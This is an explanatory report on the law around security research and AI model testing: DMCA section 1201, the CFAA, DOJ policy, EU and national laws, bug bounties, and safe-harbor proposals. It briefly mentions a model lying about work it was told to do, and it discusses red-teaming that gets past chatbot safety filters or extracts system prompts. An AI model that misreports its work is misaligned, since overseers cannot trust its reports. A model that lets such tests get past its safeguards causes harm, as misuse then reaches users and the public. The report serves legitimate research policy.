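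California law may offer more protection. A 2014 state statute makes it unlawful to penalize a consumer for a protected statement about a seller, and consumers can sue for a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for a first violation. Closing a tester's account in retaliation for a review could count as penalizing her, but she would have to prove that the company acted for that reason and that she was a consumer. No widely reported decision applies the statute to an AI researcher.

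Without such a law, the tester has to rely on the contract. OpenAI's terms let it suspend users who break them or whose activity could cause risk or harm to the company, and users can appeal to its support team. Anthropic's terms let it suspend access at any time without notice. Anthropic now refers users to an appeal process, though Longpre and colleagues found none in 2024. Even a tester who proved a suspension was wrongful would recover little, because both contracts generally limit the company's liability to the greater of the user's recent fees or $100.

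### Researcher access under the Digital Services Act

European Union law gives some researchers a right that private terms cannot remove. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give qualified researchers access to data that is publicly accessible on their services. This rule applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has formally designated. The researchers can work for universities or nonprofits, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content.

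Researchers can also request internal data. A national regulator must first approve them and their project, under a procedure that took effect on October 29, 2025. The company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a serious security problem, but it cannot simply refuse.

On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. It objected that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from scraping public data and that X's application process put up unnecessary barriers. X had relied on a similar scraping ban in its American suit against the Center. The fine also covered X's paid blue check marks and its advertising archive. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

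Whether chatbots are covered depends on what they do and where people use them. An online platform is defined as a service that distributes users' information to the public, so a private conversation with a chatbot does not fit. A chatbot that searches the web looks more like a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months ending in September 2025, well above the threshold for designation, and in early 2026 the Commission was considering whether to designate it. Grok, xAI's chatbot, is built into X, which is already designated. In January 2026 the Commission began investigating how X had assessed the risks of adding Grok.

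Designation would help some AI researchers more than others. Grok's replies on X are public, so a researcher could ask to collect them in bulk. ChatGPT conversations are private, so a researcher who wanted records of how often ChatGPT's safety filters fail would need a regulator's approval. The nonprofit in the invented example wants to send a chatbot new prompts and record the answers. The Act gives researchers access to data a company already holds, so it would not clearly entitle the nonprofit to run that test or get its account back.

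## How did security researchers gain legal protection?

Security researchers look for flaws that attackers could exploit, which often requires breaking a digital lock or getting into a computer in a way its maker did not intend. In the United States, the DMCA restricts the first and the CFAA restricts the second. Researchers had little protection from either law in 2001, but they gradually gained it over the next two decades from copyright officials, judges, prosecutors and eventually the companies whose products they tested.

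### Felten and the recording industry

In September 2000 a music-industry group called the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) invited the public to attack several technologies meant to prevent music piracy. A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, found ways to defeat the watermarking technologies, which hide faint signals in a recording. Accepting the prize money would have required the team to keep its methods secret. The team gave up any claim to the money and wrote a paper for a conference in April 2001.

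Two weeks before the conference, Felten received a letter from Matthew Oppenheim, SDMI's secretary and a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001) accepted that the team seemed to want to do scientific research. But he argued that the contest's online agreement allowed people only to attack the samples provided, and that publishing the results could expose the team to a DMCA claim. He sent copies to Princeton's general counsel, the head of Felten's department, and the commanding officer of the naval laboratory where the conference's program chair worked.

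The team withdrew the paper. Felten (2001) told the conference that its reviewers had "enthusiastically recommended" publication. In June the researchers sued, asking a federal court to declare that the First Amendment protected their right to publish. The industry then promised not to sue them for presenting the work at another conference in August, and the government told the court that scientists studying access controls were not subject to the DMCA. The judge dismissed the case in November. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) represented the team. Its *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) quotes Felten saying he would have preferred "an enforceable court ruling" but would take the government and the industry at their word.

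Other researchers had no such assurances. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, told the court that he had found severe flaws in an Intel system for protecting digital video. According to EFF's *Felten v RIAA*, he would not publish the details because he sometimes traveled to the United States and feared a lawsuit or arrest. The fear of arrest was reasonable, since in July 2001 the FBI had arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk in Las Vegas about the weak protection on electronic books. Sklyarov's employer sold a program that removed the protection. A jury acquitted the company in December 2002.

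### The Boston transit card

In 2008 three MIT undergraduates found weaknesses in the fare cards of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority, which runs Boston's subway. They planned to present their findings on August 10 at DEF CON, a hacking conference, and advertised the talk with the words "Want free subway rides for life?" They met the authority on August 5 and agreed to give it a short summary of the flaws, but refused to hand over their presentation.

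The authority sued on August 8 under a part of the CFAA that forbids transmitting a program, code, command or information that intentionally damages a computer. The next day, a Saturday, a judge issued a temporary restraining order that barred the students from giving out information that would materially help anyone get around the fare system. They did not give the talk. The authority had meanwhile filed their slides in the public court record.

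A second judge lifted the order on August 19 and refused to replace it with the five-month ban the authority wanted. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2014), he thought the CFAA probably covered technical transmissions to a computer, not a talk to an audience. He also doubted that the authority had shown the $5,000 loss the statute required. The authority dropped its claims against the students in October, and by December they were helping it improve the system.

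The authority's complaint about timing was fair, since five days was too short to repair a citywide fare system. But the order was based on a weak claim, and it still lasted just long enough to stop the talk.

### What the DMCA forbids

Section 1201 of the U.S. Code's copyright title defines circumvention broadly. It includes decrypting or descrambling a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a measure that controls access to it, without the copyright owner's authority. Congress had mainly films and music in mind, but copyright covers computer programs too. A researcher who decrypts her own car's software to look for brake faults, without the copyright owner's permission, therefore circumvents an access control. The owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act without proving loss, and willful circumvention for financial gain is a crime.

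Congress included exceptions for research, but they were too narrow to cover most of it. The reverse-engineering exception covers only work needed to make one program operate with another. The encryption exception covers only research into flaws in encryption, and the researcher must first make a good-faith effort to get permission. Courts also consider whether the researcher is studying, employed or trained in the field, which can count against the many skilled researchers who taught themselves.

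The security-testing exception requires permission from the computer's owner or operator. Courts consider whether the researcher used the results solely to improve that owner's security or shared them directly with the developer, so a researcher who published her findings could not be sure the exception protected her. She loses both the security-testing and encryption exceptions if she breaks any other law, including the CFAA.

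This uncertainty delayed a warning to the public in 2005. Alex Halderman, one of Felten's graduate students, discovered that copy-protection software on Sony BMG's music CDs created security holes in customers' computers. He and Felten spent several weeks consulting lawyers before saying anything, and another researcher exposed the problem first.

### The security research exemption

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt users of particular kinds of work from the ban on circumvention. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Applicants must show that the ban is likely to prevent lawful uses. Felten and Halderman won an exemption in 2006, but it covered only music CDs like Sony BMG's. A 2010 exemption covered security flaws in computer games.

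In 2015 researchers asked for an exemption covering all software. General Motors, John Deere and trade groups for carmakers, medical-device makers and software companies opposed all or part of the request. They argued that the built-in exceptions were enough and that manufacturers often authorized outside research. The federal agencies for transportation, the environment, and food and drugs also had serious reservations, according to the Federal Register (2015). The Register of Copyrights agreed with the researchers that the built-in exceptions were inadequate, but thought they had presented little evidence about systems such as power plants and air traffic control. She recommended a narrower exemption, which the Librarian adopted and later widened.

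| Year | What researchers could test | Conditions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Consumer devices, voting machines, land vehicles, and implanted medical devices that no patient would use | A "controlled environment"; no violation of any other law; a one-year wait, except for voting machines |
| 2018 | Software on any lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator agreed | An environment designed to avoid harm, which could be outside a laboratory |
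| 2021 | The same | Breaking another law no longer cost researchers the exemption, though they could still be liable under that law |
| 2024 | The same | None |

*Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, by the University of Colorado law clinic (TLPC) that represented Felten and Halderman in 2018, explains the reasons for that year's changes. The clinic had argued that the words "controlled environment" suggested a laboratory, although researchers sometimes need to test a system where people use it. It also argued against the condition about other laws, but lost. Three years later, the Justice Department supported removing that condition, according to the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021).

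Nobody opposed renewing the security exemption in 2024, according to the Federal Register (2024). The renewed exemption lasts until October 2027, when researchers will need another renewal. The Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for AI research in 2024 (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

To qualify, a researcher must bypass the lock "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw. She must work in a setting designed to avoid harm, use what she learns primarily to make the devices or their users safer, and not help anyone infringe copyright. She may bypass the lock on a thermostat she bought, but if it sends data to the manufacturer's server, she needs the operator's permission to bypass a lock on that server.

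### The ban on sharing tools

The exemption does not let researchers share the programs they use to break locks. A separate part of section 1201 forbids anyone to make, provide or "traffic in" a tool designed primarily for circumvention, and Congress gave the Librarian no power to grant exemptions from it. Before the first exemptions took effect, the National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) pointed out that distributing a tool appeared to be illegal even if the recipient could lawfully use it.

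The ban also covers manufacturing a tool. If a court applied that to a script a researcher wrote for her own tests, the exemption would protect almost nobody. Publishing a tool is a more realistic worry, because other scientists may need the code to check a result. The built-in encryption exception lets researchers share tools with collaborators and people verifying their work, but only for encryption research.

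Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, challenged section 1201 because he wanted to publish a book on security research that included code. The government eventually told a federal appeals court that the ban did not cover his academic book. In 2024 the same court rejected a broader argument that the law violates the First Amendment. Researchers can therefore describe a flaw with reasonable confidence, but they take more risk if they post a program that unlocks the product for anyone who downloads it.

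### Website terms and the CFAA

Congress passed the CFAA in 1986, and it now applies to practically any computer connected to the internet. A company that sues under it usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

The statute forbids access "without authorization" but does not define the phrase, and some prosecutors argued that users lost their authorization when they broke a website's terms. In 2008 a jury convicted a Missouri woman, Lori Drew, over a fake MySpace profile used to torment a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. The judge threw out the conviction because the government's theory would have made it a crime to lie about age or weight on a dating site.

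Researchers who study discrimination often have to break such terms. Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove of Northeastern University wanted to create fictitious job seekers and employers on hiring websites to test whether the sites' algorithms ranked people differently by race or sex. The websites prohibited false information. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, they and other researchers asked a court in Washington to rule that the First Amendment protected this work.

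Judge John Bates decided in March 2020 that he did not need to answer that question, because breaking a public website's terms was not a crime under the CFAA. He reasoned that terms are often long, unclear and easy to change, and that the government's reading would let every website owner write criminal law. His ruling helped the two researchers, but it did not bind other judges.

The Supreme Court narrowed the statute in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had accepted about $5,000 to look up a license plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for work. The Court held 6–3 that he did not exceed his authorized access by using the database for a forbidden purpose. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorized access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or databases, and his reasons for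 using the areas open to him don't matter. The majority noted that the government's reading would cover an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy.

In a footnote, the justices left open whether a contract can put an area off limits or whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can do so. A company can therefore still argue that its terms closed off part of its service.

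### The Justice Department's 2022 policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy, section *9-48.000* of the department's manual for prosecutors, was unchanged as of May 2026. The department borrowed the Copyright Office's definition of good-faith research, but it added online services and dropped the requirement that researchers lawfully acquire the device or have the operator's permission. The policy can therefore cover testing a company's website without its permission.

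Prosecutors may not bring a case just because someone broke the terms of a service that is open to the public. They generally need to show that code or settings divided the computer into areas and that the defendant knowingly entered a forbidden one. If a company sends someone a clear cease-and-desist letter, the department treats her access as unauthorized once she has read and understood it, though she can still point to the policy on good-faith research.

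It is unclear how much this changed in practice. When it announced the policy, the Department of Justice said it had "never been interested" in prosecuting such research, and *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, an alert from the law firm Jenner & Block, questioned whether prosecutors would handle cases differently. But researchers could now show the written policy to an employer or a university lawyer who thought their work was too risky.

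The policy guides federal prosecutors only, and a defendant cannot enforce it in court. Andrew Crocker, a lawyer at EFF, told SC Media that a future administration could withdraw it at any time and that it did not protect researchers from civil lawsuits. He also objected to the word "solely" in the policy, because researchers often hope for payment or recognition as well as better security.

States have their own computer-crime laws, and their prosecutors can ignore the federal policy. In October 2021 a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* found that a Missouri government website exposed teachers' Social Security numbers in the code it sent to every visitor's browser. The newspaper told the state and held the story until the state removed the pages. Governor Mike Parson called the reporter a hacker and asked for a criminal investigation. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges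 four months later, but the federal policy would not have stopped him from bringing them. Washington State's computer-crime law is unusual in exempting "white hat security research".

### How companies came to promise not to sue

Companies can solve much of the CFAA problem themselves by authorizing research in advance. Many now do this in a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a flaw and what testing the company allows. A bug bounty program adds payment for useful reports.

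Early bounty programs often did not promise researchers legal protection. In 2017 the drone maker DJI announced a bounty program before publishing detailed rules. The researcher Kevin Finisterre reported that the company had exposed security keys and customer data, and DJI offered him $30,000. He then received a letter that mentioned the CFAA and a contract he thought would silence him without protecting him. He turned down the money and published his account.

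The Justice Department had issued a model framework for disclosure programs that July, and in 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered most civilian agencies to adopt a policy promising not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. Companies such as HackerOne, which runs disclosure programs for other organizations, spread standard wording. HackerOne includes its legal safe harbor in new programs by default and has added separate terms for AI research.

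GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has a fairly typical safe harbor. It promises not to sue or call the police over research that follows its policy, or over accidental or good-faith violations. It treats the research as authorized under the CFAA, waives its own DMCA claims, and sets aside any conflicting rules in its website terms. Researchers must stay within the program's scope, avoid disrupting the service or compromising data beyond what the program permits, and ask first if they are unsure.

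If a test reaches another company's server, that company can still sue, although GitHub says it will make known that the researcher followed its rules. GitHub also reserves the sole right to decide whether a violation was in good faith. HackerOne recommends against such a clause, because a company embarrassed by a report could use it to withdraw the protection. It advises the two sides to settle disagreements by referring to common practice, and says companies should never remove a safe harbor retroactively.

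In return, companies usually want coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. A company gains little by giving up its right to sue if it learns about the flaw only when criminals do. Researchers had often published at once because companies ignored private reports, so a deadline gave companies time to fix the flaw and gave researchers a date when they could publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days.

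Some policies set no deadline. Anthropic's disclosure policy for flaws in its computer systems asks researchers to do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists, and not to reveal it without notice from the company. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic as saying it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. If a company with such a policy keeps postponing the fix, the researcher must choose between staying silent and risking her protection.

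In 2015, manufacturers asked for a disclosure rule in American copyright law, but the Register of Copyrights found opinion too divided to write one. She settled for the condition that researchers use their findings primarily to improve security.

### Laws in Belgium, Portugal, Germany and the United Kingdom

Belgium protects researchers by statute even if the company they test has not promised them protection. Its first such rules took effect in February 2023, and a 2024 law added deadlines. A researcher must notify the organization and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours of finding a flaw and send both a full report within 72 hours. The researcher must not intend fraud or harm, do more than is necessary to prove the flaw, or publish the flaw without the center's consent. These rules make Belgian law more predictable than American law for researchers who want to report a flaw,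 but the consent requirement gives them less freedom to warn the public.

Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. It requires researchers to report flaws immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity center, and to delete, within ten days of the fix, any data they obtained. They may earn their normal pay but may not seek any other financial gain. The law rules out several methods, including phishing, password theft and attacks that overload a system.

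German law has been much harsher. In 2021 a programmer investigating a fault for a client found a readable password in software from a company called Modern Solution. The password opened a database with information on about 700,000 shoppers. He reported the problem, and the company went to the police. A court fined him €3,000 in January 2024, and a higher court upheld the conviction that November.

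The same month, the German justice ministry published a draft law that would have protected people who access a system to find a flaw and intend to report it, if the access was necessary for that purpose. The government collapsed two days later, before parliament could consider the draft. The next coalition promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty but had not changed the law by the end of that year.

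The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime, with no defense for research or the public interest. Security companies have campaigned for years to add one. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a defense for researchers who find and report flaws within certain limits. Parliament had not enacted it by the end of that year, so British researchers still needed permission from a system's owner or had to rely on prosecutors not to charge them.

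### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Companies have long objected that criminals will use these protections as an excuse, and some criminals have tried. In 2016 two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury later convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 2025 and rejected his argument that the agreements had retroactively authorized the hackers' access.

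Those hackers would not have qualified for protection, because the conditions depend on what a person did as well as what she calls herself. The Justice Department's policy excludes people who look for flaws in order to extort the owner. Someone who copies a whole customer database when three records would prove the flaw also has trouble claiming that she tried to avoid harm. Belgium's 24-hour reporting deadline makes it harder for an intruder to falsely claim to have been doing research after the police arrive, since a genuine researcher should already have sent a report.

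In 2015 manufacturers also warned that attackers could use what honest researchers published. A good-faith requirement does not prevent this, because the researcher and the attacker are different people. Coordinated disclosure reduces the risk by giving the company time to release a fix, though customers who never install it remain exposed. Keeping the flaw secret is also risky, because an attacker may already have found it.

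Requests for payment remain the hardest to judge. A researcher who writes "I have found a serious flaw and will send the details for $10,000" may only want the kind of reward other companies pay, but the message looks a lot like extortion. She is much safer sending the details first and asking about a reward afterward.

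## Do the protections for security research cover tests of AI models?

The research exemption in American copyright law and the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy both protect people who look for a "security flaw or vulnerability". Some AI tests clearly fit that description, such as getting a chatbot to reveal another customer's conversation. But a researcher who finds that a hiring model gives lower scores to applicants with typically Black names may not have found a security flaw, because nobody has broken into anything and the model may be working as its developer built it to.

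The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose Hacking Policy Council campaigns for legal protection for researchers, says existing protections may miss other kinds of AI testing, including tests for inaccuracy, toxic language, copyright infringement and fake sexual images. It adds that companies' own disclosure policies generally leave out flaws unrelated to security. Google made this distinction when it opened a bounty program for AI flaws in October 2025. It offered money for reports of attacks that steal data or make a model take unauthorized actions, but asked people to report harmful answers through the product's feedback button.

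| What the test looks for | Is it security research? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot revealing another user's conversation | Yes |
| An AI agent sending a user's files to a stranger | Yes |
| A chatbot giving instructions for a weapon | Arguable |
| Different scores for equally qualified job applicants | Probably not |
| Wrong or dangerous health advice | Probably not |
| A model lying about work it was told to do | Probably not |

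It is hard to say whether the protections cover a test that gets a model to give weapon instructions. A way past the model's safety filter looks like a vulnerability because the filter exists to prevent misuse, but it doesn't expose the company's computers or its customers' data.

A test that falls outside the definition may still be legal, but a researcher facing a legal threat can't rely on the protections and has to show that the law never prohibited what she did. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused testers an exemption but gave them some help with that argument.

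### The request for an AI research exemption

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss asked the Copyright Office for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and the policy company OpenPolicy supported him but wanted the exemption to cover research on other harmful output too. These groups eventually settled on the phrase "AI trustworthiness research". A group of academics, several of whom had written the 2024 safe harbor paper with Longpre, joined them.

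The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) sets out the barriers researchers described. AI companies require accounts and can close them, limit how many requests a user may send, and build in safeguards that block some requests and answers. Researchers worried that getting past any of these might count as circumvention, and that the legal risk added to the fear of losing an account.

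The head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote to the Office in April 2024 to stress the value of research into AI safety and trustworthiness. Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the department and members of Congress called for specific legal protections.

The exemption's opponents were an association of app developers, the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. No AI developer filed an objection in its own name. The disc organizations feared that the exemption would cover disc players with AI features. The copyright owners said the researchers had not identified any digital lock they needed to break, and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which the Office had no power to change.

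### Why the Copyright Office refused

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, largely agreed with the copyright owners about the obstacle. She called the research socially important and thought it probably did not infringe copyright, but recommended against the exemption. The Librarian of Congress adopted all her recommendations, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

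Perlmutter concluded that AI companies' control over their own services, not the ban on circumvention, was preventing this research, and that companies could still close researchers' accounts if she granted the exemption. She cited a line from Longpre's paper, which had argued that legal protection alone would not stop suspensions. The researchers had made that argument to get protection from suspensions as well, but it helped defeat their request for the exemption.

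She also doubted that most of the testing was circumvention. Section 1201 protects measures that control access to a copyrighted work by requiring a key, a password or something similar. The encryption on a film disc, for example, blocks access until a player supplies the key. A chatbot accepts almost any question, and its safeguards are meant to prevent certain answers. As far as the evidence showed, the system processed a prompt that drew out a forbidden answer the same way as any other prompt, so the researcher had not broken or bypassed an access control.

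Passwords are access controls, and Perlmutter warned that hacking a login system could violate the law. But most trial courts to consider the question had held that using a valid login without permission is not circumvention. By that reasoning, a researcher who opens a new account after a ban may break the company's terms but does not violate section 1201. A limit on the number of requests is not an access control, because it only slows users down and doesn't require credentials. Perlmutter added that she was not endorsing violations of a company's terms.

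The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the request. It agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and request limits but disagreed about prompts that extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Developers often give a chatbot such instructions, called a system prompt, and train it not to reveal them. NTIA thought that a researcher who got the chatbot to disclose them would be circumventing a technical lock. The Office rejected this too, but its reasoning is less convincing here than for prompts that elicit a biased or dangerous answer, because the hidden instructions may have their own copyright and the company is trying to keep users from reading them.

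Perlmutter found no researcher who had abandoned an AI project because of section 1201. One team had left Baidu's chatbot out of its main study after repeated account suspensions, but had not said that it feared a copyright claim. Reid Southen, an artist whom Midjourney had repeatedly banned, had opened new accounts and finished his project. Perlmutter also worried that an exemption could do harm by implying that anyone outside its terms was breaking the law.

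Her demand for examples was reasonable, since an exemption is supposed to solve a problem that the statute causes. But researchers who abandon a project out of fear rarely publish about it. Longpre and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence came from researchers who had gone ahead with their work, so it could not show how many had given up.

### What the refusal left uncertain

A tester threatened under section 1201 can now quote the Copyright Office's reasoning in reply. A judge would probably take the Office's view seriously but would not have to follow it. The Office also considered only the kinds of testing the researchers had described, on AI services that run on the developer's computers. It did not decide whether the same tests violate the CFAA or a company's terms.

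Encryption remains a problem for tests that aren't about security. Suppose a phone maker encrypts a small AI model stored on its phones, and a researcher decrypts the one on her own phone. The security exemption can protect her if she is looking for a flaw that would let attackers read messages, but probably not if she wants to know whether the model describes women and men differently, even though she does the same thing to the phone in both cases. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law likewise concluded that section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security.

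NTIA had suggested a simpler solution: interpreting the existing security exemption to cover at least some tests for bias and other harmful output. Perlmutter declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption. She also pointed out that the exemption would not help someone testing a company's chatbot without permission.

Any future request will face the same difficulty. An exemption that requires the company's permission doesn't help uninvited testers, but removing that requirement would let people get past locks on servers they have no right to use. Perlmutter said she would have "significant reservations" about that. Large models cost money to run, and she thought heavy testing might affect companies' ability to offer free or cheap services.

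She invited researchers to try again in the next rulemaking if they had better evidence. New petitions were due by August 24, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The Office has grouped the petitions into ten classes. Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents must respond by February 22, 2027, and final replies are due on March 22. In *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter, Gayed (2026) counted 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions. The classes it describes include captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, none of which would cover tests of a hosted chatbot. Any proposed exemption for AI testing would have to be in one of the remaining classes.

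The existing exemption for security research seems likely to be renewed. The U.S. Copyright Office said in October 2026 that the Register intends to recommend keeping every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, which will need a full review. Renewal would extend the security exemption to October 2030, but would not by itself widen it to cover tests for bias or bad advice.

The Justice Department could also protect testers. Soon after the 2024 refusal, the Center reported that the department was exploring protection under the CFAA for people who disclose AI flaws, but by May 2026 the department had not added any to its charging policy.

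### The 2024 safe harbor proposal

A company can allow research on its own models without permission from the Copyright Office. In March 2024, while the exemption request was pending, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers for a legal safe harbor to protect researchers from lawsuits and a technical safe harbor to protect them from account closures. More than 100 researchers, lawyers and journalists signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

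The paper compared OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several already promised not to sue security researchers, but mostly for research on traditional problems such as unauthorized access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation of why they had enforced a rule. After reading an early draft of the paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the paper still described the limits as unclear.

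Their proposed promises would cover research into any behavior of an AI system, including behavior that the usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems the company has included;
- report flaws promptly, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal;
- avoid disrupting services, destroying data or harming other users;
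- stop and report immediately if they come across other people's private data, then delete their copies.

The most important condition, according to the paper, is that the company should not be the sole judge of good faith. If a dispute reached court, a judge would compare what the researcher had done with the published rules.

The proposal gives researchers less protection against lawsuits by other companies. Its draft promise commits the developer only to make known that the researcher acted in good faith, so she would still have to pay her own lawyer. This is less than the paper's abstract suggests when it speaks of "indemnifying" safety research, which normally means covering someone's losses. The paper also notes that in some places it is illegal to knowingly generate certain material, particularly images and videos, even as part of a test. It recommends that governments issue clear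 guidelines and, where appropriate, protect such testing by law.

For closed accounts, they suggested two methods. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the company could trace. The approving organization would be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan in a similar role for research on its social media data. Alternatively, the company could keep control of access but run an open appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended.

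With advance approval, a company would not have to guess why an account is asking hundreds of dangerous questions. But the paper acknowledges that a company might choose only a few partners or exclude its critics. An appeals process would be more open, although a tester could lose weeks of work waiting for a decision, and by then the company may have replaced the model she was testing.

### Flaw reports and paid programs

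In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group of researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which dealt mainly with what happens after someone finds a flaw. They proposed a standard report form, disclosure programs that cover more than security flaws and include a legal safe harbor, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

The shared system addresses flaws that affect many products at once, which are less common with ordinary websites. Hundreds of products may use one developer's model, and a flaw found in one company's model may also exist in its competitors'. A researcher who reports only to the company whose chatbot she tested may leave most affected users exposed. She also can't expect that company's safe harbor to protect her when she tests other products for the same flaw.

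A standard form would also help because AI models do not always give the same answer twice. A company that makes only a few attempts to reproduce a rare flaw may never see it, and could then reject a genuine report. If the form recorded the model version, the settings, the number of attempts, and how often the flaw appeared, staff would know how long to keep trying.

Some developers have since paid people to look for ways past their safeguards. Anthropic began an invitation-only program of this kind in August 2024, and OpenAI opened one on biological risks in July 2025. OpenAI selected the participants and required them to sign confidentiality agreements. These programs allow invited testers to do work that the usage policy would otherwise forbid, but they don't protect a nonprofit that chooses its own subject and wants to publish the results.

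### HackerOne's AI safe harbor

In January, HackerOne (2026) released its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt with or without the company's older safe harbor for security research. HackerOne defined good-faith AI research separately because the techniques and results of AI testing often do not fit the usual rules for reporting software flaws.

An organization that adopts the framework agrees to treat such research as authorized and not to take legal action over it. It also gives researchers a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service. Without that exemption, a company could welcome red teaming and still sue researchers for breaching its terms of service.

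The adopter also promises to support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim over the authorized work. HackerOne did not say that this includes paying for a lawyer. The commitments it announced also do not include keeping a tester's account open, though the exemption from the terms should remove the most obvious reason for closing it. The framework so far resembles the legal half of the 2024 proposal but lacks the technical half.

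The safe harbor's biggest limitation is that it covers only AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. Suppose a hospital offers patients a chatbot that a startup built using a large developer's model. If the hospital adopts the safe harbor, the startup and the developer can still object to a test that reaches their systems. Conversely, HackerOne told the Copyright Office in 2024 that a model's owner might take part in a research program while the businesses running copies of the model did not. A careful tester would therefore have to find out who operates each part of the product, which companies often don't disclose.

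HackerOne's announcement named no AI developer that had adopted the framework. It listed Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the framework. A tester should check that the developer's own disclosure policy contains the framework's wording before relying on it, and save a dated copy of the policy.

### Objections to protecting AI testers

Criminals may pose as AI researchers, as some have posed as security researchers. A developer's promise not to sue gives them very little, because the promise that Longpre and colleagues drafted protects only people who follow the rules. The risk of being sued for breaking the terms of service also does little to deter someone who is using a chatbot to plan a fraud.

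A promise to keep accounts open is riskier. A company has to decide within minutes whether to block someone who keeps asking about dangerous chemicals, long before anyone can judge whether that person followed the rules. The paper concedes that the main challenge is telling researchers from malicious users without placing much burden on developers. Advance approval is probably necessary for the most dangerous subjects. For a study of bias or bad financial advice, an appeal after a suspension should be enough, since mistakenly letting a malicious user continue would do less damage.

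Another objection is that even honest testers may publish details that help attackers. In the studies that the U.S. Copyright Office reviewed, researchers had redacted harmful answers or shown only a few examples. Coordinated disclosure also helps, but less for AI models than for ordinary software. One update can often remove a software flaw completely, but a model trained to refuse one dangerous request may still answer a slightly different one, so the details could remain dangerous after 90 days.

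A researcher in that position can publish the failure rate and a general description of the method, while giving the prompts only to the company and to independent reviewers. She would lose some of the protection that American courts have given to scientists who disclose their data and methods, but reviewers who can confirm her results would make up for part of that loss.

Waiting 90 days also makes little sense for some findings. The nonprofit in the invented example reported that 240 of 2,000 answers were unsafe, a number that would not help anyone misuse the chatbot. If a safe harbor made the nonprofit withhold that number for 90 days, the delay would mainly protect the company from bad publicity. The waiting period should therefore apply only to details an attacker could use, not to overall results.

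Companies may also receive more reports than they can read, especially now that AI can write a plausible one in seconds. In January 2026 the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports after receiving too many worthless ones written with AI. But payment attracts many of these reports, and a safe harbor does not have to offer it. A company can also require a standard form and evidence, and reject reports that lack either. More bad reports do not make the promise not to sue more expensive, though someone still has to sort through them.

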